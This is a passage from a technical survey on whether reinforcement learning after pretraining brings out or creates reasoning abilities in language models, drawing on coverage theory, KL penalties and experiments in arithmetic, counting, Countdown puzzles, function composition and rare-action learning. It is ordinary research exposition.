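The average is even less useful for long replies, because the loss on a whole reply tends to grow with the number of tokens. Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee from the loss alone that requires about exp(KL/ε) samples for a failure rate of ε. For a divergence of 10 nats and a failure rate of 10%, the guarantee would require about 10⁴³ samples. Models do much better in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to the length of the problem, but coverage did not get worse. Within a single training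 run, the divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well when the model had few attempts, but coverage predicted it better when the model had many.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work well. They describe the link between coverage and methods such as GRPO as "less well understood". According to Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) shows that reinforcement learning needs a form of coverage to explore with a feasible amount of computation. If good replies are missing from the training data, even a model that matches the data perfectly may not cover them.

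### Telling elicitation from creation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a way to decide whether training has brought out an ability or built one. They borrow the notion of free energy from physics, where a system trades low energy against high entropy. For a policy q, they define it as

F(q) = average energy of replies + β KL(q ‖ ρ)

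If a reply's energy is its negative reward, the policy with the lowest free energy is the best policy under a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, fits the same formula. A reply then has low energy if it is more common among the examples than in the base model. Li and Liu conclude that training on rewards rather than examples, or the reverse, doesn't determine whether an ability is new. Examples from a stronger model can teach a weaker one things it would never have tried, while rewards may only increase the frequency of answers the model already gives.

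The formula adds little to the earlier mathematics, so the proposal depends on what Li and Liu call accessible support, their version of effective support. They sort behaviours into four groups. The first are common in the base model, and training makes them more consistent. The second are rare but turn up with enough sampling, and training makes them common. Li and Liu count both as elicitation. The third require a series of unlikely steps, so the model needs something more to reach them, such as search, feedback on steps or outside tools. Li and Liu count this as creation. The fourth have zero probability in the base model, so they require new information or a different model.

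The ten-step solution is hard to classify under Li and Liu's scheme because the answer depends on whether "behaviour" means the whole solution or a single step. The whole solution has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so a laboratory that can draw a million samples is very unlikely to find it, but each step is easy to find at 10%. If feedback on steps makes the solution reliable, this counts as creation under the scheme. But every update along the way made a fairly common step more common, which looks like elicitation.

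Suppose instead that the model practises on easier problems, with a reward only at the end, and this makes the ten-step solution reachable. This meets the definition of creation because the accessible support has grown. The mechanism resembles elicitation, though, because the training involved no search, step feedback, tools or outside information.

Another difficulty is that Li and Liu's budget limits optimisation as well as sampling. If the optimisation budget covers the training run, then whatever the run achieved was accessible beforehand, and training can never create anything. To avoid this, an evaluator would have to fix the number of samples and the sampling settings in advance, apply them to the untrained model, and state whether the claim is about whole solutions or their parts. Li and Liu accept that accessible support has no unique measure and offer it as a diagnostic idea. If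 the evaluator states these choices, the idea can support a claim that training made ten-step solutions reachable within a million samples, which is narrower than claiming that training created the ability to reason.

### When problems share weights

The support argument is most convincing for a model that works like a table, with a separate entry for every reply to every prompt. Success on one problem then has no effect on the others. A neural network uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that rewards one reply also changes the probability of replies the model has never produced. Li and Liu write that "no optimizer can amplify behaviors that are never generated or evaluated". This is true when a behaviour's probability is exactly zero, but training a network on something related can make an untried reply more probable.

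Small improvements in shared skills can have a large combined effect. Suppose practice on short problems raises the chance of getting each step of the ten-step solution right from 10% to 50%. The chance of getting the whole solution right rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 1,000, even though the model has never solved the problem or been rewarded for it. About 6% of groups of 64 attempts now contain a success, which is enough for a reward at the end to start working. Experiments are needed to find how common successes must be before the model starts improving rapidly, and researchers have measured this in models whose starting probabilities they set by hand.

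Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theorem already covers a model that uses one set of weights for every prompt, so shared weights don't refute the base model barrier. But the theorem describes the worst case, where features can be chosen so that hard prompts have almost nothing in common with easy ones, and training on the easy prompts then doesn't help with the hard ones. Their artificial task was close to this case, since prompts in different clusters relied largely on separate weights. The theorem also assumes fixed features, while training a real network changes them, so the network may come to treat two problems as similar when the base model did not.

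Wu and colleagues show that when correct replies earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the best policy under a KL penalty never makes a correct reply less probable than it was in the base model. Its pass@k therefore can't be lower than the base model's for any k. If a model trained on this objective can no longer solve a problem that its base model sometimes solved, the cause must be how the model was trained rather than the objective itself. For instance, training may have used too few samples, or updates for one problem may have disturbed the answers to another.

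## Counting and arithmetic beyond the training range

Practice on short problems can in theory make a longer problem solvable, because a network uses the same weights for both. Number tasks are well suited to testing this. If a model has only practised sums of up to seven digits, the next step is eight digits. A program can check the answers exactly, and researchers can generate as many fresh problems as they like, so a model can't have memorised the test. It is much harder to say which competition mathematics problems lie just beyond what a model has seen.

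Researchers know the full training range only when they train a model from scratch. A model pretrained on web text has probably seen long sums already, so its "range" refers only to the problems used in reinforcement learning. Some experiments train the model on the longer problems themselves, while others train on easier problems and test on harder ones. Success on problems larger than any in training shows that the model learned something more general than a set of answers. It doesn't show that training created a new capability, because the base model may already solve some of those problems.

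### An adder that treats long numbers as short ones

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, taught a small language model to add. The model has 85 million weights, uses the GPT-2 design, and reads and writes one character at a time. They first trained it on worked examples with numbers of up to N digits, then used reinforcement learning on numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise.

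The model writes out its working on a scratchpad in a fixed format. For 1381 + 1328, the first line lists the digits of both numbers, adds the last pair (1 + 8 = 9), and records a 9 in the answer and a carry of 0. The next line copies both numbers without their last digits and adds 8 + 2 = 10, which puts a 0 in the answer and makes the carry 1. After two more lines, the lists are empty and the model writes 2709. The individual additions don't get harder as the numbers get longer, so a model that knows the procedure mainly has to copy longer lists of digits.

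The model goes wrong when it copies a number's digits into a list. A model trained on numbers of up to three digits has never written a list of four. When it copies 1381, it may skip a digit and write 1, 3, 1. A model trained on up to five digits closed the bracket after the fifth digit instead of writing a comma and the sixth. In both cases, the model then adds the shortened number.

Vassoyan and colleagues call these decision points critical tokens. A wrong choice at one of them always led to a wrong sum. The model was also less certain at these tokens. On a scale from 0, when every character is equally likely, to 1, when a single character has all the probability, certainty at critical tokens was 0.33 below the average for other tokens in a model trained on numbers of up to three digits, and 0.13 below it in one trained on up to seven.

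Even before reinforcement learning, the models could add some numbers longer than any in their training. The table gives the share of sums they got right when both numbers had the same length.

| Longest numbers in pretraining | That length | One digit more | Two digits more | Three digits more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 digits | 98.9% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 9 digits | 96.4% | 78.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
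| 11 digits | 91.2% | 75.1% | 30.7% | 0.2% |
| 13 digits | 93.0% | 88.9% | 67.7% | 20.4% |

The main experiment used reinforcement learning to train the seven-digit model on eight-digit sums. Before this training, the model already got about half of these sums right, or 69% when one of the numbers could be shorter, so any improvement counts as elicitation. It got no nine-digit sums right, so a gain there would be much stronger evidence of a new ability.

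Models pretrained on numbers with more digits started reinforcement learning with higher scores, but their scores tended to level off. Their remaining mistakes were mostly copying slips and repeated characters, which followed less of a common pattern. Vassoyan and colleagues suggest that these mistakes may take many more training steps to correct.

### Relaxing the penalty where the model is unsure

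To add an eight-digit number, the new policy has to depart from the base model at a few characters and can match it nearly everywhere else. An ordinary KL penalty discourages those departures. Suppose the base model gives the right character at one critical token a probability of one half, and the rest of the sum is easy. Making that character certain adds only 0.69 nats of KL divergence. But the penalty in this experiment had a weight of 5, against a reward of 1. If training balances the two as in the formula for the best policy, the penalty for certainty is about 3.5, which exceeds the reward for the whole sum, and the best policy gets the character right only 55% of the time.

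The measurements fit this picture. Under the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right character at critical tokens often rose during training and then fell back to about where it had started. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty at each character by the base model's certainty, raised to a power:

weighted penalty = certainty^k × log [π(a|s) / ρ(a|s)]

Here s is the text so far, a is the next character, and k was 150 in the main experiment. The power k has to be high because the model is almost completely certain at most characters. With an alphabet of 50 characters, an even choice between two of them has a certainty of 0.82, and 0.82 to the power 150 is less than a trillionth, so there is almost no penalty for changing that choice. When the model gives one character 99.9% of the probability, the certainty is 0.998, and about three quarters of the penalty remains.

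The model learned eight-digit sums better with the weighted penalty, and it kept a high probability on the right characters. The size of the benefit is less clear. Vassoyan and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine random seeds and several values of k. The weighted penalty did only slightly better when k was between 10 and 500, with wide margins of error, and performance collapsed when k was 10,000. They report no run with a lighter ordinary penalty. Since the penalty's weight was as high as 5, reducing it everywhere might have helped as much.

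Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't deal with a base model that is confidently wrong. Suppose the model closes the bracket with 99.9% probability where it should write a comma. Because its certainty is high, most of the penalty stays in place, and the penalty for making the comma certain would be about 25 times the reward. The comma would also turn up only once in a thousand attempts, so training would rarely have a success to learn from. They mention that a Bayesian estimate could account for uncertainty in the model's weights as well as the spread of its predictions, but they left this out because they treat the pretrained model as fixed.

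*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar distinction to RLVR. It keeps tokens that carry facts close to their original probabilities and gives more freedom to tokens where the reasoning could change direction, using the model's uncertainty to tell them apart. In its samples, the most uncertain tokens were mainly words that connect steps of reasoning, while the least uncertain mostly carried facts or completed a word. In the addition task, however, the uncertain tokens were commas and brackets, and they mattered because of the length of the number.

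### When no attempt at the new length succeeds

The seven-digit adder had successes to learn from. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model has none. They trained small networks of about 45 million weights to replace each character of a string with another according to a fixed table, so that 4CMKQ becomes RG6U5. They padded every string to eight places. In one test, they pretrained the networks only on strings of five and six characters, then applied GRPO either to those lengths or to strings of seven characters.

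The model got every seven-character string wrong both before and after GRPO, even when GRPO trained it on strings of that length. When the pretraining data included some seven-character strings, GRPO helped, and the gain in exactly correct answers peaked at 21% when those strings made up 12.5% of the mixture.

Ni and colleagues connect this failure to a proof that the best policy under a KL penalty only reweights the base model's answers. But the penalty is very unlikely to have caused it. The penalty's weight was 0.005, so with a reward of 1 the best policy could multiply the odds of success by about 10⁸⁷. More likely, the model never produced a correct string, so no group of attempts contained a success. With the settings they list, the model made at most about 31,000 attempts in training. The test therefore shows that success was too rare to find in a short run, but it doesn't show that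 the base model could never succeed.

The models also failed on five-character strings when pretraining concentrated on six and seven characters. In the examples Ni and colleagues print, the model replaces all five characters correctly but then writes two padding marks where the answer needs three. It did this even when a third of the pretraining strings had five characters, and GRPO did not correct it. A model that reliably makes the same mistake can fail to learn the correct answer even when its own answer is only one symbol off.

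A model can also score zero even when some of its less probable answers are correct. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models to multiply multi-digit numbers, using examples of which only some included the working. When that share was small, accuracy stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. Accuracy was measured with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so it doesn't show how often less probable answers were correct. After the researchers switched to GRPO, accuracy on five-digit numbers rose quickly and the answers became longer. Accuracy rose only if the pretrained model's answers already correlated somewhat with the right ones. Plausibly, the pretrained model sometimes wrote out the working and sometimes guessed, and GRPO made it write out the working more often.

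A model can also learn to solve long problems by first learning shorter ones. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of multiplication problems with different numbers of digits. When the digit counts were closely spaced, the model learned the shorter problems first and then the longer ones, although nobody had set an order. When there were large gaps between the digit counts, the model made no progress on the longer problems for a long time, and it never improved on some of them.

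Their theory explains the pattern with a simplified network that already performs each single step perfectly and only has to learn which step comes next. With a reward only at the end, long problems initially give an exponentially weak learning signal. Learning a somewhat shorter problem strengthens that signal, because both problems use the same rule for choosing the next step. If the jump in length is too large, the signal from the short problems fades before the longer ones can supply their own, and training stalls. The model trains on every length in these mixtures, so the result explains how it can learn a length it rarely solves at first. It doesn't show how far learning extends beyond the longest length in the mixture.

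### From easier counting problems to harder ones

In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion weights, on easy problems and tested it on a mixture that included harder ones. In one counting problem, the model must take the integers from 1 to 100, keep the even ones, then keep those divisible by 3, and count the 16 that remain. Harder problems may use a wider range of integers or more operations. The researchers gave each problem to ten models and called it easy if at least two thirds of them solved it, and hard if no more than a third did.

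Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 31.3% of the test problems. After GRPO on 100 easy problems it solved 21.9%, because training became unstable. With 200 easy problems it solved 40.0%, and with 500 it solved 44.2%. It also solved 44.2% after training on a mixture of 100 easy, medium and hard problems, though the text of the paper gives 50.0% for the same model. Each figure comes from a single training run.

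Bauer and colleagues conclude that training on easier tasks can carry over to more complex ones, but their counting results support this only weakly. The test included both easy and hard problems, so the overall score could rise without any improvement on the hard ones. In their breakdown by difficulty, they describe the models trained on easy counting problems as failing on harder questions. Hard problems may have larger numbers, more operations or an unfamiliar operation, so even a gain on them would not show that the model had learned to count over a longer range.

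The other tasks gave mixed results. In one, the model had to track particles as they moved and turned on a grid. Training on 200 easy problems raised accuracy from 26.1% to 56.7%, and it improved on all four types of question. Training on easy problems brought a smaller gain in a task about graphs (networks of points and lines), and the models did not get beyond the easy part of the test. Many answers in the graph task reached the length limit before giving a result.

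Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, returned to the counting task with a clearer boundary between training and test problems. The training problems covered ranges of 10 to 200 integers and took two to five steps. A separate test used ranges of 201 to 1,000 integers and took six to eight steps. Training started from Qwen3-4B-Base, the version before post-training, and Chaudhry measured a problem's difficulty by how often this model solved it in eight attempts.

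On new problems within the training range, the base model got 67.3% right, and the best group of models trained on only 100 problems of mixed difficulty averaged 78.8%. Most of the gain came on problems that the base model had solved at most once in eight attempts. On these, accuracy with greedy decoding rose from 29% to 58%.

Chaudhry also drew 64 answers to each of 100 test problems. The base model solved 98.0% of them at least once, while the groups trained with GRPO averaged between 95.7% and 96.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Training had made occasional successes reliable, which is elicitation. But the base model left only two problems unsolved, so this test could hardly have revealed a new ability even if training had produced one. Repeated sampling can be more informative on harder benchmarks, where the base model leaves more problems unsolved.

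These runs had no KL penalty to keep the models close to the base model, so a penalty can't explain why they solved no more problems than the base model in 64 attempts. Other things did limit how far the models moved. Chaudhry trained only a small set of added weights, leaving the original network fixed, and the runs lasted only 300 steps.

Chaudhry could not reproduce the gain by training the base model on its own correct answers to the same problems. The resulting models scored between 65.9% and 69.6%, hardly different from the base model, even with the best of nine combinations of settings for each of three sets of training problems. GRPO also trains on incorrect answers and keeps sampling new ones as the model changes. Formatting accounts for part of another gain. When the models sampled answers at random, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 77.1%, but a reward for clear formatting alone raised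 it to 60.3%.

On the harder ranges, the base model scored 25.0% and the trained groups averaged between 30.8% and 33.8%. Chaudhry draws no conclusion from these scores, because the trained models wrote much longer answers and often reached the limit of 4,352 tokens, which earned a score of zero. The base model reached the limit on 13.0% of its answers, and the group that did best within the training range reached it on 47.5%. That group got about 59% of its finished answers right, compared with 29% for the base model, but this comparison isn't fair either, because answers to easier problems are more likely to finish.

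### Puzzles with more numbers

In the Countdown puzzle, a player gets several numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses every number once and equals the target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three and four numbers, then tested them on puzzles with five and six. The table gives the results for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights.

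| Numbers in the puzzle | Solved in 32 attempts, before | Solved in 32 attempts, after | Average accuracy, before | Average accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (in training) | 42% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| 4 (in training) | 0% | 93% | 0% | 82% |
| 5 (not in training) | 2% | 68% | 0% | 36% |
| 6 (not in training) | 1% | 41% | 0% | 10% |

The largest model, with 7 billion weights, went from solving 8% of five-number puzzles to 75% when given 32 attempts at each, but fell back to 61% by the end of training. Unlike the counting test, this one left plenty of room for improvement. The objective included a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.001, compared with a reward of 0.9 for a correct expression, so it would have done almost nothing to stop the model from learning a rare solution.

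Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many samples someone is willing to draw. Park and colleagues found that the base models did little better than random guessing on the shorter puzzles, assuming each answer tries about ten expressions. Their count of distinct patterns implies at most about 67,000 expressions for five numbers, so blind guessing at ten per answer would find a particular solution about once in 6,700 answers. Someone who drew tens of thousands of answers per puzzle would therefore probably solve most of the puzzles, and could say that those solutions were within the base model's effective support. But the trained model is right 36% of the time, which guessing at that rate can't match. Training gave it a way of searching that also works on a larger puzzle.

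They also removed the pattern A/B + C and 14 related patterns from the training puzzles, then tested whether the model could still learn to use them. For each pattern, they sampled 1,024 answers to each of ten test puzzles, for a total of 10,240 attempts. The base model used A/B + C correctly 127 times, and the trained model did so 5,631 times. For one of the longer patterns, A/(B + C) + D, the count rose from 0 to 619. The base model could produce this longer pattern, and wrote it 18 times on other puzzles, but never used it where it solved the problem. This is evidence that practice on some patterns can teach a model to use another that the base model never used correctly in 10,240 attempts.

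A puzzle's difficulty depended on the structure of its expression as well as its length. Among four-number puzzles, the models most easily learned expressions that split into two equal parts, such as (A + B) × (C + D). They had more trouble learning A/(B − C/D), where the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out the complicated part that follows. When Park and colleagues had a model write each operation before both of its inputs, expressions with the complicated part on the right were no longer much harder than those with it on the left. The choice of training puzzles also mattered. With three-number puzzles alone, none of three runs succeeded, because the models learned only to earn the small reward for correct formatting.

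The smallest model's average accuracy falls from 82% with four numbers to 36% with five and 10% with six, so success one step beyond the training range doesn't mean the model has a rule for every length. Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* tests where such a rule breaks down by asking more than a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols in longer and longer lists. The models counted accurately up to some length and then failed abruptly, often giving round numbers such as 500 or 1,000 that were far from the true count. Variants that reason at length before answering used several times as many tokens, but the length they could count accurately changed little and sometimes fell.

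Dai and Fan's study did not involve further training, but it suggests why a model might count correctly just beyond its training range and fail soon after. In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, they found internal activity that rose with the count until the length where the answers went wrong. The model made its first error at 27 items. They compare the mechanism to counting on fingers, with a limited supply of internal states. If they are right, a model that learns to count to 20 might also manage 25 because it has a few states to spare. Only a test with much longer lists would distinguish it from a model that can count any list.

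## Experiments in which the prior is built by hand

If a commercial language model solves a new kind of puzzle after reinforcement learning, it may have learned the method during that training, or it may have learned it in pretraining and rarely used it. Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by writing the training data themselves. In the strictest version, they generate every example and train a small network from scratch, so they can count how often each skill and each combination of skills appears in the data. In a looser version, they teach an existing language model something invented, such as functions with meaningless names. The model can't have been trained on those functions before, but it retains general habits from its earlier training.

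### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used the looser version. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names like func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes", and another puts brackets around every letter. They showed the definitions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and had it work out some outputs. They then kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and trained the model on what remained, so that it had to remember what each function does.

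This model was then trained with reinforcement learning on problems that nested one function inside another, with a reward only for the correct final string. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the nested training problems, though the model had learned each of them separately. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to about 15% on four, although the training problems never nested more than two.

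Two other models began from the same point and did much worse. One practised only single functions and reached about 90% on them. If mistakes within functions had been its only difficulty, it should have solved about 81% of problems with two functions and 73% with three. It solved fewer than 25% with two and almost none with three, so passing one function's output to the next was a separate skill the model had to learn. The other model practised on two-function problems using rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers and trains the model on the correct ones. It solved only 15% of new two-function problems and never more than 2.6% of problems with three functions.

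Given enough attempts, the base model could already solve most two-function problems, so it caught up with the trained model on them. On five-function problems, the gap grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Training therefore rewarded correct solutions that the base model could already produce, but the largest gains with many attempts per problem were on deeper problems that were not in training.

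On three-function problems, the base model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers and misread it in more than a third. After training on two-function problems, it never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors were within a single function. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence of a new skill. But the model was pretrained on large amounts of code, which surely included nested function calls. The first stage of training may even have made it less likely to use what it had learned about nesting, since all of the roughly 116,000 examples contained exactly one function. Reinforcement learning may have partly restored an ability the model already had.

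Practice on nested string functions also helped with a different task, Countdown. After this practice, a model that had separately learned the basics of Countdown solved 35% of three-number puzzles, up from about 17%, with no reinforcement learning on Countdown itself. Practice on single string functions raised the figure only to about 20%. A model that had practised nested functions but had not learned the Countdown basics failed completely.

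In some tasks, practising single steps is enough for a model to solve some multi-step problems it could not solve before. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, invented notations for four algebraic systems. In one, each state is three letters, and combining two states adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C therefore gives B, D, B. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families practised single combinations, then took a test that required two to five combinations in a row. Before training, the models had failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on those they solved that often.

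As in the ten-step example earlier, small gains on each step compound over a whole problem. Raising accuracy on each step from 30% to 70% raises the chance of completing five steps from 0.24% to 17%. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on whole problems closely followed the product of the accuracies on the steps. Their models could presumably work through a long expression and mainly lacked accuracy, while Yuan's model was fairly accurate on single functions but didn't chain them.

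Some of the problems that looked impossible may have been solvable, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt still fails 128 times in a row 28% of the time. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had previously mastered, which can happen because training raises the average reward without necessarily preserving each skill.

### Checking every step

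In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) object that Yuan's experiment can't distinguish learning to combine functions from amplifying patterns in Llama's pretraining. They used the strict version. Their puzzles use an alphabet of 20 letters and a set of rules for replacing a letter with a string. Each step applies one rule in either direction, so if a rule turns l into dff, the model may expand l to dff or contract dff to l. They pretrained a network from scratch on chains of these steps that weren't directed at any goal. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving it a long word and rewarding it for contracting the word to the single letter they had started from.

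The model had to finish within 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, a solution that applies one rule at a time fits within the limit. At difficulty 2 it is one step too long, and each further level, up to difficulty 5, adds another step. Training used the first three levels. Above difficulty 1, the model generally has to compress its work. It can do this legitimately, or it can cheat, since the reward depends only on the format and the final letter. But the rules are known, so a program can check every step afterwards.

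Only two kinds of shortcut are valid. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, a macro step does both contractions in sequence, turning bae directly into a. A parallel step makes two unrelated contractions at once.

With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2, one at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After training, the model solved problems at all five levels within 16 attempts. It first improved at single-rule steps. Macro steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps became common even later. By the end, most macro steps were ones the model had already used at earlier checkpoints.

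Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also produced many more invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a small calculation. Leaving out details such as the KL term, GRPO makes a type of step more common when

share of successes that contain it − share of failures that contain it

is positive, and less common when it is negative. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and both failures. The result is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and copies both successes in full, including the invalid step.

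The order of steps in the pretraining data also mattered. When contractions often followed one another, macro steps appeared earlier and in greater numbers. A second dataset had about the same overall share of contractions but fewer in a row, and the model pretrained on it rarely developed macros. The model needed pretraining examples that applied several rules in succession, because frequent examples of each rule were not enough.

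A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify circuits of logic gates. Meaningless symbols stood for the gates, and the model first learned to remove one gate at a time. This starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted a 128-token limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After training with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at the four harder levels within 16 attempts. All of these solutions included at least one valid macro.

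The table shows which simplifications the trained model could make in one step. ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", and X and Y stand for any part of a circuit. The first stage of training included no examples of these simplifications as single steps.

| Simplification | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
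| X and (Y ⊕ not Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

In each of the first three, part of the expression is always true or always false, so the model can remove it. The fourth depends on a different idea, and the model never used it. In training, the model learned an operation that works with new variables and in one closely related case, but it did not learn to simplify in general.

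The token limit affects what counts as new here. Qwen3-4B solved nearly every circuit that fitted the limit, so with more room it would probably have solved many of the longer ones gate by gate. Training created the ability to solve these longer circuits within 128 tokens, but the base model may already have been able to simplify many of them at greater length.

### How rare is too rare?

In all these experiments, the base model had some successes on the training problems. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a training run needs. They invented a text game in which a player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. A key and a hammer lie beside the chest. Normally the key opens it 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing, but 5% of chests have changed so that only the hammer works. The game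 shows the same message whenever the key fails, so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed chest.

An ideal player uses Bayes' theorem. After k failures with the key, the probability that the chest has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

which is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If only one attempt remains, the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes 44%, so the player should try the key twice and then switch.

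The researchers pretrained small networks, most with 10.7 million weights, on 9 million games played by a scripted player. This player switches to the hammer with a probability equal to its belief that the chest has changed, which is 57% after two failures. The networks copied it closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10% and 77%. Both changes were toward the better choice, which is the key after one failure and the hammer after two, even though the key wins most games.

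To make the right switch rare, the researchers mixed in games by a second player, who keeps trying the key until it has failed four times. Depending on the mixture, the pretraining data showed a switch after two failures in anywhere from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000 such decisions. The researchers then ran GRPO from ten base models at each of seven levels of rarity, with groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts and 102,400 attempts per run.

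The game has nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. A rule counted as learned if the probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than 5 percentage points. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned none, 53 learned all nine and 19 learned some. At the three rarest levels, where the switch made up at most one in 232 decisions in the data, none of the 90 runs learned to switch. Training made the switch even rarer there, because the key kept earning rewards and the hammer almost never did.

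In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to the hammer there rose by 93 percentage points. Successes on other obstacles had evidently taught it to switch tools after repeated failure. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not look inside the networks, but all the rules have the same structure, so the model may use a single mechanism for all of them. A model can therefore learn to take an action in a situation where it never tried that action during training, provided the same skill succeeds often enough in other situations.

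Whether a run took off, meaning that it learned more than half the rules, depended on how many groups could be expected to include a win with the hammer. If q is the chance of such a win in one attempt at a given problem and N is the group size, then

expected successful groups = sum over all groups of [1 − (1 − q)^N]

The researchers computed the expected number of successful groups from the base model before training. A run had about a 10% chance of taking off when that number was 10, a 50% chance when it was 35, and about a 90% chance when it was 80.

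Suppose each attempt at any problem has a 0.1% chance of success. A group of 16 attempts then has a 1.6% chance of including a success, so it takes about 2,200 groups, or 35,000 attempts, to get 35 groups that include one. If success is possible on only one problem in 20, as with the changed chests, it takes about 44,000 groups.

Group size makes little difference when successes are this rare. With groups of 64, the first calculation gives about 560 groups and 36,000 attempts. Group size matters more when a group is likely to contain several successes, because the extra ones add little. Larger groups also mean fewer different chests for the same number of attempts. A run with groups of 256 covered 400 chests, of which about 20 had changed, so at most about 20 groups could contain a success. One of ten such runs took off, compared with nine of ten with groups of 4 or 16. When the researchers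 presented the same 400 chests eight times each, with eight times as many attempts, all ten runs took off.

More training also let most runs learn a switch that had seemed out of reach. When the data showed the switch once in 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times the usual budget took off, almost exactly the 15.1 predicted from the count. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies that half the runs would take off with about 40 times the budget. Extra training worked better in one continuous run than in repeated fresh starts from the base model. Nine of ten base models took off in a continuous run, but only three of ten took off in any of eight fresh starts that shared the same total budget.

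Hardly any of the experiments in this section tested a strong pull towards the base model. Yuan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, and Abdulsalam and colleagues used a weight of only 0.001. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues left the penalty out of their main runs but also tested a weight of 1, which is 25 times the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Runs with this penalty needed about 1.5 times as many successful groups to take off. Lowering the learning rate had a larger effect, doubling or tripling the number of successful groups needed.

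That test shows how the penalty affects the start of learning, but not how far learning can go. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of weight 1 on the total divergence, the best policy can multiply the odds of one action against another by at most 2.7. If the base model switches in one of every 23 decisions, the best policy could therefore switch in at most 11% of them. That would be enough for the rule to count as learned, but the player would still retry the key nearly 90% of the time.

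### A seed in the pretraining data

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied the base model's pretraining data instead of the training budget. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on arithmetic word problems. The same calculation could appear as a story about animals in zoos or about schools in cities. Pretraining included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but school problems with only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, with up to 20 operations each. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

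When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to longer school problems. With 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. So the base model needed enough short school problems to connect the school vocabulary with the arithmetic it had learned from zoo problems, but it did not need long school problems.

The 1% figure is not a general threshold. The pretraining data contained 10 billion tokens, so 1% is about 100 million tokens of school problems. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where the school problems covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations, 0.1% was enough for the model to improve on school problems even if reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. In the key-and-hammer game, when switching was frequent enough in the data, models also learned to switch on rules that had appeared in only 900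 of the 9 million games, or 0.01%. They had already learned most of what they needed from other rules.

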